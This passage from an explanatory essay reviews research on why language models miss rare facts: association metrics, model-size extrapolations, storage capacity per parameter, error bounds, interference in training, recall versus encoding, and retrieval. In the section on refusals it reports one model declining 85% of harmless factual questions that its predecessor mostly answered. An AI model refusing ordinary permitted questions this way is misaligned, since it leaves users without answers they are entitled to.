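The fraction compares how often the two names occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose two names each occur in 10% of documents, always together. By chance, they would occur together in 1%, so the fraction is 10 and I is about 0.33. If they still share 10% of documents, but one occurs in 20% and the other in 40%, the rate expected by chance is 8%. The fraction is then only 1.25, and I falls by a factor of ten, to about 0.03, even though the number of shared documents is the same.

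Jiang and colleagues then take the logarithm of I, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and call the result MI. A final step brings in the model's number of parameters, Φ, to give size-dependent mutual information, or SMI:

SMI = MI^(1 + 1/log₂Φ)

They tested SMI on 12,671 facts of 15 kinds and 24 models with 14 million to 176 billion parameters. For each fact, they wrote 20 unfinished sentences, such as "[name] was born in", and had each model complete each one 20 times. They grouped facts with similar SMI scores, averaged the accuracy in each group, and fitted a straight line to the averages for each model. For models above 1 billion parameters, these lines had an R² (the share of the variation in accuracy they explain) between 0.72 and 0.87. Lines based only on the logarithm of the shared document count had an R² between 0.57 and 0.78.

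SMI's advantage over the count of shared documents was greatest for rare facts. Among the fifth of facts with the fewest shared documents, the count had an R² of 0.05 for the largest Pythia model, while SMI had an R² of 0.76. Part of the count's low R² is unavoidable because counts vary less within this group.

Almost all of the improvement comes from the mutual information (MI). Adding the adjustment for model size raised R² by only 0.003 to 0.004 on average. The exponent is 1.033 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1.027 for one with 176 billion, so a fact with an MI of 0.5 has an SMI of 0.489 in the small model and 0.491 in the large one. Φ has to be the full number of parameters, because entering it in billions would mean dividing by zero for a model with 1 billion parameters.

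Size matters far more than this in practice, but each model has its own fitted line, which accounts for the difference. Someone planning a new model could use SMI to estimate which groups of facts it would do better on. To predict its accuracy, they would also need the new model's fitted line, which SMI doesn't provide.

The high R² values also describe averages over groups of facts. When SMI is used to predict the largest Pythia model's accuracy on individual facts, the typical error is about 27 percentage points (the square root of the mean squared error, 0.075). The model's accuracy on most facts was below 20%. Judging by the spread of accuracies Jiang and colleagues report, predicting the average accuracy for every fact would work about as well. SMI seems useful for predicting a model's average accuracy on a large set of facts, but nearly useless for predicting whether the model can state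 a particular one.

The examples of Paris and the sports club are weaker support than they look. Csepel is a district of Budapest, so a model could work out the answer from the club's name. The formula also doesn't explain the contrast between the examples. It multiplies by P(s,o), which is about 22,000 times as large for Paris and Europe as for the sports club's pair, so Paris and Europe get the higher score unless the two names occur together hardly more often than chance predicts. If they occur together less often than that, I is negative and the method excludes the pair. Completing "Paris is located in" with "France" is also little evidence that a model doesn't know Paris is in Europe.

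The wording of the prompts also lowered the averages behind a broader claim in the paper. Even at the maximum SMI of 1, the fitted accuracy was only 53% to 63% for the four models that Jiang and colleagues plotted, and they read this as evidence of an upper bound on what pretraining can teach. But for birthplaces, one model's accuracy ranged from 19% to 28% depending on the unfinished sentence used as the prompt, and some of these sentences were odd, such as "[name]'s cradle was in".

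The scoring may also have a problem in the other direction. The four smallest Pythia models each scored at least 80% on exactly 598 facts and below 20% on nearly all the others. A model with 14 million parameters is unlikely to have learned 598 facts so well and almost nothing else, so the ceiling may be due to the test as much as to the models.

### How large a model would rare facts need?

Larger models do better on rare facts, but how much better is disputed. Kandpal and colleagues found that the accuracy of the BLOOM models on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters (R² of 0.98). Extending that line, they estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ (a quintillion) parameters to match humans or a strong system trained for the task. The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ (a quadrillion) as an example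 of the size that rare questions would require. An appendix explains that the size varies with the models and the set of questions, which may account for the difference.

Both figures come from extending the line far beyond the data. The largest BLOOM model is about 300 times the size of the smallest, but 10¹⁸ parameters is almost 6 million times the size of the largest. A good fit across the BLOOM models is therefore weak evidence that the line stays straight up to 10¹⁸.

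Other early studies found even less benefit from increasing model size. Mallen and colleagues concluded that it helps mainly with popular facts. Sun and colleagues found that LLaMA models with 33 billion and 65 billion parameters were about equally accurate on tail questions, at 8.8% and 8.7%. Gottesman and colleagues found that going from 170 million to 1 billion parameters helped with facts whose two names appear together in at least 100 passages, but had little effect on rarer facts. These comparisons cover fairly small increases in size, though, so a slow improvement would be easy to miss.

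As models grow, their accuracy may follow an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Li assumes such a curve for each of seven levels of obscurity, with the steep part at larger model sizes for more obscure facts. The measured gains are consistent with that. Li fitted straight lines to the accuracy of 93 open models, and a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points on average across all levels. It added 7 points at the easiest level, 30 at the fourth, 8 at the sixth and 2 at the seventh. On this view, the rarest facts are still on the first flat part of their curve, and a straight line fitted there will greatly overestimate the model size needed.

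The formula that Smith and colleagues fitted to 16 models shows how much the shape matters:

quality = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19

Here P is the number of parameters, which has to be in billions for the published coefficients to make sense, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. For the topic with 32 works, the formula predicts a quality of 0.01 for a model the size of the smallest BLOOM and 0.24 for one the size of the largest. A straight line through those two points would reach 0.9 at about 3 × 10¹⁸ parameters. The curve itself reaches 0.9 at about 33 trillion, a hundred thousand times fewer. (Smith and colleagues give approximately 50 trillion, perhaps because they used unrounded coefficients or a different calculation.)

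Scholarly references are a different task from trivia, so the figure of 33 or 50 trillion does not replace the estimate by Kandpal and colleagues. The curve is also an assumption, and accuracy on the rarest facts might level off well below 0.9. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout, where the formula predicts 0.56.

Closed models have scored higher than any open model on obscure questions. Li's sixth level consists of questions that an open model with 1 trillion parameters got wrong and Gemini 3.1 Pro got right. GPT-5.5 answered 67% of them correctly, while DeepSeek V4 Pro got 16.5% when answering directly. On the seventh level, where Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed, the best models scored 22% to 28%, though Li warns that some of that is luck. These results make a requirement of 10¹⁸ parameters look implausible for many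 obscure facts. They can't refute it directly, because the questions are different and OpenAI doesn't publish the size of GPT-5.5. Li estimates its size at about 5 trillion parameters, but bases that on the model's accuracy, so using the estimate here would be circular.

Better training methods have not clearly reduced how large a model must be to recall facts. Li found that among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Models of the same size can still differ considerably, by up to 0.23 on Smith and colleagues' quality score.

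Adding text about a subject may be cheaper than enlarging the model. In Smith and colleagues' formula, having ten times as many works on a topic raises the predicted quality about as much as doubling the number of parameters. For a topic with only 32 works, that means having 320, which is still a tiny amount of text, whereas doubling a model is very expensive. The comparison rests on a correlation, however, and additional works usually add new facts as well as repeat old ones. Collecting more of the web indiscriminately would probably help much less because large collections tend to cover the same subjects in similar proportions, as Kandpal and colleagues point out.

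## Why rare material is lost during training

Training adjusts a model's parameters to fit every document in the corpus, but the model usually can't state a fact that appeared in only one document. The parameters can hold a limited amount of information, and how much they do hold depends on how often the training material repeats it. Updates on common material can also undo what the model learned from a rare example. Some facts are missing from the corpus entirely, so a model of any size has to guess them or decline to answer.

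### How much a parameter can store

Computer scientists measure information in bits. If a fact has n equally likely answers, storing it takes log₂ n bits. Li gives the example of the year in which an institution was founded. Most such years fall within a range of about 500, so one of them takes

log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits

Put another way, nine yes-or-no questions can single out any one of 2⁹ = 512 years.

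Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies to measure how many bits a model can store. Each person's details were random, so a model could get them right only by storing them. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) repeats the test on a different type of model and reports that one biography contains about 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

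Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. A million biographies contain 47.6 million bits, so storing them would take about 24 million parameters at the higher rate and 48 million at the lower one. The 2-bit rate held even when the researchers rounded each parameter to 8 bits.

A fact can receive a thousand exposures in fewer than a thousand passes through the corpus. The earlier version of the paper, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), notes that a single pass through a large web collection might contain the capital of the United States a million times. A village poet's birthplace might occur only once. Neither storage rate was measured on facts that rare, but the drop between 1,000 and 100 exposures suggests that models store them much less efficiently.

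Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and calculated

bits memorized = bits needed to describe the data without the model − bits needed with it

The probabilities that the model gives to the data determine how many bits are needed to encode it. A token with a probability of 1/8, for example, takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The researchers trained models of the same size on larger and larger datasets until the number of memorized bits stopped rising. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, it leveled off at about 25 million bits. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 memorized bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

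These limits are small compared with the amount of text in a modern training run. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. Storing a single founding year would take up the capacity available for almost 4,700 tokens. When they trained models on real text, the models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. With more data, the models memorized less of each passage and learned more of the patterns that passages share. A detail that appears in only one document is presumably among the first to be lost.

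Researchers disagree about whether the number of facts a model can hold grows in proportion to its size. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained tiny models on up to 49,920 random facts, showing them each fact as many as 40,000 times, and looked for the smallest model that got every fact right. They found that the width a model needed, meaning how many numbers it uses to represent each token, grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For the largest set, the model had only 4,617 parameters, not counting its table of tokens.

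However, most of the information must be in the table. Each entity had its own token and therefore its own row, and the table made up 99% of all parameters. The 49,920 facts contain about 700,000 bits, but the 4,617 parameters outside the table could hold less than 150,000, even at 32 bits each. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest sets, close to the figure from the invented biographies.

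Another experiment used 9,216 facts about only 96 entities, with 96 relations. This kept the table small, but the model had to be much wider, and the total was about 1.8 bits per parameter. The suggestion that large language models may hold substantially more than earlier studies estimated therefore seems premature. The estimate of two bits per parameter looks fairly robust for isolated facts that a model sees very often.

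Limited capacity can't fully explain missing facts. At 2 bits per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters could store more than 350 billion founding years. Basareh and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that about a trillion parameters could memorize all of Wikidata. Much of a real model's capacity goes to language, code and other skills, but it should still have room for many of the obscure facts it gets wrong. The Wikidata estimate assumes that every fact is repeated roughly 100 times, which doesn't happen in an ordinary corpus.

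### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

If facts take up space, the facts a model can state put a lower limit on its size. Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes uses this reasoning to estimate the sizes of closed models. It has 1,400 questions, with 200 at each of the seven levels.

Six models of increasing size determined the levels, from one with 0.5 billion parameters to one with a trillion, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the third model answered a question correctly but the second did not, the question went into level three. Questions that all six got wrong went into level seven. The line that Li fitted to the results of the 93 open models has this form:

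accuracy = α log₁₀N + β

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, β is a constant, and the slope α is the gain mentioned earlier, about 16 points per tenfold increase in size. The line has an R² of 0.91. Li solves the equation for N to estimate the size of a closed model.

Because the line relates accuracy to the logarithm of model size, small errors in accuracy cause large errors in the estimated size. A model that scores 8 points above the line appears 10^(8/15.9) ≈ 3.2 times as large as it really is. Li's 90% prediction band extends by about the same factor in each direction. For GPT-5.5, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a band from 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion.

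The high R² also partly reflects how Li chose the questions. Li dropped about 15% of the candidates as probably ambiguous because a smaller model answered them correctly and a larger one got them wrong. Some probably were ambiguous, but the filter also favors questions on which larger models do better, which strengthens the measured relationship with size.

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Among the 41 such models, total size predicted accuracy better than the number of parameters active at one time (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), as one would expect if different parts of the model store different facts. The contrast may be weaker than it looks, because most of these models have similar numbers of active parameters, as Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) note in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. When they compared the typical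 error in predicting a model's size, it was only about 13% worse for active parameters.

#### Facts and procedures

Li separates facts from procedures because they respond differently to better training methods. A better-trained model may learn a more compact version of a procedure such as addition, but it still has to store the founding years of 1,000 unrelated museums separately.

Changes in scores over time fit this distinction. Some researchers claim that a model half the size can match a given model's capability about 3.5 months later. If this applied to obscure facts, accuracy on Li's questions should rise by 1.29 percentage points a month at a fixed size, ten times the statistically insignificant gain that Li measured. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that depend more on reasoning, open models of a given size gained about 2 points a month.

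Fact storage could still become more efficient. Information theory sets a minimum number of bits for storing a founding year, but it doesn't limit a parameter to holding 2 or 4 bits. A parameter stored with 16 bits could in principle hold up to 16 bits of information. The flat trend shows that developers had not found a way to use the extra capacity by June 2026, or perhaps had not tried very hard.

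#### Refusals and faulty questions

Li's final scoring gives no credit for a wrong answer or a refusal, so a model that declines to give answers it knows looks smaller than it is. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the fifth level, the older model refused 15% of questions and the newer one refused 85%. If the two models were the same size, the 21.5-point difference would make the newer one look about 22 times smaller. Li therefore treats size estimates for models that often refuse as lower limits.

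Penalizing wrong answers would favor cautious models, but it introduces other problems. Sturb and LawrenceC checked the first version of the study, which had such a penalty, and found that the code raised any negative score for a level to zero, although the paper said it did not. This mostly helped small models, which guess more often. They also flagged 131 questions (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong, many of them about researchers who share a name with someone else. Fixing both problems lowered the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

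In a reply to Sturb and LawrenceC, Li agreed that the method could not reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. The revised version dropped the penalty and 89 faulty questions, which brought the estimate to 4.7 trillion. The finding of no improvement over time held up in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC ran, and it is much better supported than any estimate for a particular model.

On Li's questions, models also did worse on the less-mentioned facts about famous subjects. For prominent institutions and places, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Models gave the right founding year for academic journals more often than the journals' prominence would suggest, perhaps because many citations include a journal's name and dates.

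### Facts that occur once or never

Even unlimited storage wouldn't help with a fact that is missing from the corpus. The number of facts that occur exactly once in the corpus gives a good indication of how many are missing.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the corpus. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next statement from the same source will concern someone new:

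items seen exactly once / total observations = 200 / 1,000 = 20%

We can see why by removing one of the 1,000 statements at random. There is a 20% chance that it concerns a person who doesn't appear in the other 999, and who would therefore be new to someone who had read only those.

Kalai and colleagues call this ratio the singleton rate. They prove that it sets an approximate lower limit on how often a base model, meaning one that has been through pretraining only, gives a wrong answer. With a probability of at least 99%,

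error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training statements, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is.

If the other terms are small, a singleton rate of 20% means errors on at least about 20% of birthday questions. With only 1,000 statements, however, the third term alone is about 2.4, so the formula guarantees no minimum error rate. At the same singleton rate, a perfectly calibrated model would make errors at least 8% of the time with a million statements and at least 19% with a billion. The 1,000-statement example is therefore best read as a scaled-down version of a much larger corpus.

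The bound is about people the corpus never mentions, so it does not imply that the model will get the 200 once-mentioned birthdays wrong. The model could store all 200 and still make errors 20% of the time. How well it remembers something it saw once depends instead on its capacity and the rest of its training.

#### Assumptions behind the bound

The facts have to be arbitrary in the sense defined earlier, so that no pattern helps the model infer a missing answer. The test questions also have to come from the same distribution as those in the training text. A user who asks mostly about famous people would see fewer errors than the singleton rate suggests, and one who asks about little-known people would see more. The proof also assumes that the training text has no false statements and that each fact can be stated in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these two assumptions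 fail.

The assumption about calibration matters most. For birthdays, it concerns the group of responses to which the model gives a probability above 1 in 364. The quantity δ is the difference between this group's share of the responses in the training text and its share of the responses the model generates. If δ were large, training could reduce the penalty just by scaling the group's probabilities up or down, so pretraining tends to keep δ small.

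A model's error rate can fall below the bound if the model is badly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated as a model of the training text. Training after pretraining can push a language model in this direction, although common test scoring methods reward guessing. The bound is therefore a poor guide to the error rate of a finished product.

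#### Errors without calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid errors by giving up calibration while still producing new statements. They used an earlier, simpler version of the theory, in which a model generates statements rather than answering questions. They use "innovation" to mean giving any probability to a statement that isn't in the training data.

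Their proof assumes that true statements are rare among all possible ones and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Let K be the maximum number of true statements and U the number of unseen statements. For any chosen risk ε above K/U, there is a probability of at least 1 − ε that the share of false statements among the model's new ones is at least

1 − K / (εU)

If K is a thousandth of U and the chosen risk is 5%, there is at least a 95% probability that at least 98% of the model's new statements will be false. The formula includes neither calibration nor the size of the corpus. A larger corpus leaves fewer facts unseen, but it doesn't improve guesses about those that remain.

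This conclusion depends heavily on treating all unseen statements alike. If neither "417 + 288 = 705" nor "417 + 288 = 706" appeared in training, under the theory they are equally likely to be true. This assumption is reasonable for birthdays, but it rules out generalization. In an experiment by Das and Srivastava, very simple models learned from 2,350 customer reviews and generated their own. The share of generated text that was new closely tracked the share that judges rejected. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, so the experiment provides little evidence about factual errors in large language models.

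### How common material overwrites rare material

A small model may also fail at a rare task even when it sees many examples and has enough parameters for it. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to interference. Training on any task adjusts the same parameters, so frequent updates for common tasks can undo the occasional update for a rare one.

They began with a simplified model that learns several tasks at once but has room for only a fixed number of features, the pieces of information it needs to perform them. They proved that the model does best by keeping the features with the highest utility, which is the frequency of the task multiplied by how much the feature reduces errors on it. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the examples and a rare one 5%, and that each task has five features, which reduce errors on it by 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16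 and 1/25.

| Feature | Utility in the common task | Utility in the rare task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.238 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.106 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.002 |

With room for four features, the model learns nothing useful about the rare task, because four features of the common task have higher utility than any feature of the rare one. With room for five, it also learns the rare task's most important feature. The smaller model could have learned the rare task if it had trained on nothing else.

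Training on the common task also interferes with learning the rare one. Updates for the common task shrink as the model gets less of it wrong. A large model soon learns the common task almost completely, so these updates become weak and leave the rest of its parameters unchanged. A small model never learns the common task this well, so it keeps receiving strong updates.

Huang and colleagues withheld examples of a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps, then supplied them all at once, so that the total number stayed the same. Small models improved briefly but lost nearly all of the improvement before the next set of examples arrived, while large models retained enough for later sets to improve them further.

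#### Rare tasks in OLMo models

The researchers then tested the idea by training OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with examples of two artificial tasks inserted. Both tasks used 100 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary, so the tokens' original meanings didn't help. In the comparison task, the tokens had a hidden order, and the model had to say how two of them compared. The other task was modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2.

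Each task had 10,000 possible examples. The models trained on half and were tested on the other half. The frequency of training examples ranged from about 1,000 in every batch (the text used for one update) to one every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, a run of 50,000 batches would include about 5,000 examples.

Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than small ones did. They also did better on unseen examples, so they had learned the hidden order or the rule for addition, not just the training examples. Retaining individual examples for longer may have helped them find the pattern. Modular addition was harder, and only larger models that saw it at the higher frequencies generalized.

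The spacing of the examples mattered as well as their number. The researchers inserted one example in every batch, 10 examples every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 every 100, keeping the total the same. Short gaps made almost no difference, but longer ones made the models worse at the comparison task.

Huang and colleagues also found that a model that has learned the comparison task internally represents the 100 tokens along a line, in their hidden order. For modular addition, the model represents the tokens with repeating wave patterns, which suit numbers that wrap around. Both structures were clearer in larger models and in models that had seen more examples, and they tended to be present when accuracy on new examples was high.

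The evidence for interference comes from gradients, which give the direction in which each update moves the parameters. For the neurons most involved in the comparison task, the researchers calculated the direction that would most improve performance on it. They measured how closely updates from ordinary text aligned with this direction, on a scale from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). In the model with 1 billion parameters, the average alignment was 0.00008, so ordinary text barely affected the task. In the model with 20 million parameters, the alignment averaged 0.10 with a spread of 0.09, and varied widely from batch to batch.

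This shows that ordinary text and the rare task compete for the same neurons in the small model. It is weaker evidence that one erases the other, since a positive value means an update moved the parameters slightly toward the task. The forgetting between sets of examples is more direct evidence of erasure. When OLMo models received 100 examples every 100 batches, the larger ones also retained more of what they had learned from each set.

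Reduced interference may be only one reason why larger models do better. They also need fewer examples to learn a task and can represent more complicated solutions. Huang and colleagues regard these explanations as complementary. They tested only two artificial tasks, both with a structure that a model can discover. An arbitrary fact such as a person's birthday has no such structure, so examples about other people can't reinforce it, and it may be even easier to overwrite. The researchers suggest that adding examples of a rare task might be more efficient than training a larger model, but they did not compare the costs.

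## What happens when a model is asked for a rare fact

A model asked for a minor poet's birthplace may recall it immediately or only after writing out some reasoning. If it has a search tool, it may find the answer in a document. If these fail, it has to guess or abstain. Accuracy scores treat all wrong answers alike, whether the model never stored the fact or stored it but couldn't produce it. Fixing the first problem takes more training text or a larger model, while fixing the second may take only some context or time to reason.

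### WikiProfile's test of encoding and recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a benchmark called WikiProfile to tell missing facts from inaccessible ones. The researchers, from Google Research and the Technion, took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and had a language model write ten questions about each. One fact is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The questions about it are of three kinds:

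- Two questions test encoding. In one, the model gets the start of the Wikipedia article, up to "along with bassist", and has to continue it. In the other, it gets the same passage followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. These passages are typically about 100 words long and don't contain the answer.
- Four closed-book questions test whether the model knows the fact without the passage. Two "direct" questions ask for the bassist and two "reverse" questions ask for the band, each in formal and in conversational wording.
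- Four multiple-choice versions of the closed-book questions test whether the model recognizes the answer.

Each of 13 models answered every question eight times. If c answers are correct and i are incorrect, the grade for the question is

g = c / (c + i)

and the model passes if g is above 0.5. Refusals and partly correct answers don't count either way. A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions, and it knows the fact if it passes all four closed-book questions. Calderon and colleagues always measured encoding with reasoning turned off, because a model that reasons might work out an answer it hasn't stored. They measured knowledge both with and without reasoning.

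The table shows the percentage of facts in each category for some of the models. The last four columns don't quite add up to 100 because models occasionally work out a fact they haven't encoded.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled | Neither encoded nor known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
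| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, among the strongest models of late 2025, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them.

The researchers compared rare facts with common ones, using page views of the Wikipedia article as a proxy for popularity. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts in the least viewed fifth and 99.5% in the most viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% in the least viewed fifth and 84.6% in the most viewed.

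Multiplying these figures gives the share of facts that the model both encoded and directly recalled, which is about 60% for the least popular facts and 84% for the most popular. If the model had encoded the least popular facts as often as the most popular ones, the 60% would have risen only to 63%. So by these definitions, nearly all of the difference between rare and common facts comes from recall.

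Models also did worse on reverse questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the answer was the item that comes later in the Wikipedia text (the bassist), but 74% when it was the one that comes first (the band). In the multiple-choice versions, however, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. This suggests that the models store some link in both directions. Earlier researchers, who called the weaker recall on reverse questions the reversal curse, often took it to mean that a model stores a fact in only one direction. The multiple-choice questions can be easy, though. For example, one wrong option for the band is Friends Again, which the question itself rules out.

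### Why reasoning helps

When models trained to reason did so before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Reasoning helped most with rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro's recall rose by 20.1 percentage points in the least viewed fifth and 11.3 in the most viewed, which cut the gap from 21 points to 12.5.

This is surprising because naming a bassist doesn't require logical steps. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Reasoning might make the answers more varied, so that a model that was wrong eight times out of eight is now right twice by chance. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. For example, a model asked where Oasis played their first concert could reason that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there. Or it might bring up related details that act as a cue, much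 as the Wikipedia passage does.

Reasoning made the models trained to do it more consistently correct across the eight attempts, so more varied answers can't be the main reason it helps them. The Gemma 3 models, which have no such training, became less consistent when instructed to reason step by step. Prompting alone may therefore not give the same benefit, although the models also differ in size and training data.

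The evidence for cueing over inference is weaker. Reasoning recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded, as one would expect if reasoning mostly helps the model find what it has stored. But Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that hasn't encoded a fact probably also lacks the related facts needed to infer it. They prefer cueing partly because the questions are so simple.

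Reasoning helps but requires more computation. Frontier models needed it to recall 10% to 20% of the facts, and a model can't easily predict which questions will require it. The table also slightly overstates how many facts a model gets right with reasoning turned on, since it still counts facts that the model recalled directly but got wrong after reasoning.

### Does the finding hold for more obscure facts?

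In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary for Google Research, Calderon and Yona (2026) suggest that future gains in factual accuracy may come less from making models larger or training them on more data. Whether that follows depends on how WikiProfile defines encoding and knowledge, and on which facts it contains.

Passing at least one of two tests is much easier than passing all four. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of passing any single test about a popular fact and an 85% chance for a rare one, with or without the passage, and that the tests are independent. It would encode 99.8% of the popular facts and 97.8% of the rare ones, a gap of 2 points. But it would know 81% of the popular facts and 52% of the rare ones, a gap of 29 points. These made-up results closely resemble WikiProfile's, even though in this example the passage makes no difference and no fact is stored but inaccessible.

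The example exaggerates the problem, because real tests of the same fact are not independent. In 104 comparisons, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between formal and conversational wording. Still, a good part of the result depends on how recall is defined. GPT-5 directly recalled about 65% of the facts it had encoded when it had to pass all four closed-book questions, but 83% when it had to pass only the two direct ones.

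The remaining 17% is better evidence of inaccessible facts, because the direct questions ask for the same answers as the encoding questions and differ mainly in leaving out the passage. The passage might also help a model guess, but the researchers tried to exclude facts with guessable answers. So the gap between encoding and recall seems real, but about half as large as it appears from the headline figures.

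The choice of facts limits the conclusion more. Calderon and colleagues wanted facts that models had probably encoded, so that they could study encoding even in small models. Every fact comes from the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article, and developers are likely to prioritise Wikipedia in a training corpus. Facts from the least viewed fifth of these articles are therefore rare only compared with the rest of the sample. The sample excludes subjects without a Wikipedia article, such as a village poet who appears only in one regional encyclopaedia.

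Models still score very low on questions about more obscure facts, such as those on the hardest level of Incompressible Knowledge Probes. Li did not test separately whether the models had encoded these facts, so some of the errors could be recall failures.

The Gemma 3 results suggest how both findings can be true. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, had not encoded 85% of the facts, while Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly all of them. At 12 billion parameters, encoding failures fell to 35%, but recall failures rose from 13% to 33%. Both rates were far lower in the frontier models. As a model grows, it seems to become able to produce a fact first when given its original context, and only later without it.

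If so, frontier models have stored most facts in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, but not many facts that are more obscure. Better recall would then help a great deal with moderately rare facts, while very rare ones would still require a larger model, more exposure in training, or retrieval from an outside source.

### Finding the fact in a document

Retrieval lets a model answer without having stored the fact, if the search finds the right passage. But search programs also have trouble with rare names.

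A keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving more weight to unusual words. An embedding search turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers and ranks passages by how close their numbers are to the question's, so it can match different words with similar meanings. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on PopQA. The table shows how often at least one of the top ten passages contained the answer.

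| Search method | Subjects with a frequency of 10 to 100 | Subjects with a frequency above 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 62.6% | 53.8% |
| Embedding search (Contriever) | 52.3% | 80.0% |
| Larger embedding model (NV-Embed) | 55.0% | 89.9% |
| Contriever with RPDR's extra training | 74.5% | 81.3% |

Embedding search did much better on well-known subjects than on rare ones. For a question about the birthplace of John XIX, a pope born in Rome, Contriever's top result was an article about John X of Antioch, who was born in Latakia, Syria. The program had seen few such names in training and matched mainly on "John". A mistake like this could be worse than finding nothing, because the passage gives a plausible birthplace for the wrong man.

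Zhang and colleagues improved the search by training it on more questions about rare subjects, which they chose as follows:

1. They generated questions from Wikidata about subjects with few page views.
2. They converted each question into numbers with Contriever, then had a second model try to reconstruct the text from the numbers.
3. They kept the questions that it could reconstruct well, on the theory that Contriever could learn from these more easily, and trained Contriever further on them.

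The success rate for rare subjects was 74.5% with training questions chosen this way, compared with 66.8% with the same number of random questions about rare subjects.

They then examined 50 questions on which the improved search still failed. In 72% of them, the subject's name had a complex structure or rare characters, as in the surname Noskó. Another 24% of the failures came from ambiguous questions, such as who created "Finale", which is the title of both a song and an album. Keyword search should do better on unusual names, because it needs only an exact match. Choosing between the two methods for each question raised the success rate for rare subjects to 79.1%.

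Better search also led to better answers. GPT-3.5 answered 22.7% of the questions about rare subjects correctly from memory, 30.5% with keyword search and 41.4% with the improved embedding search. For the most frequent subjects, the improved search raised accuracy only from 50.3% to 52.1%, and keyword search reduced it to 42.6%. Bad passages can evidently cause a model to miss questions it would have answered correctly from memory. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, though, and current models may be better at ignoring irrelevant text.

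A model may benefit even from retrieving documents it was trained on. Kusuma and colleagues built RETAIN, a system based on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. It retrieves ten passages from Pythia's pretraining data, and a classifier checks whether each one is enough to answer the question. If none is, the system answers "I don't know". Otherwise, Pythia answers using the first such passage.

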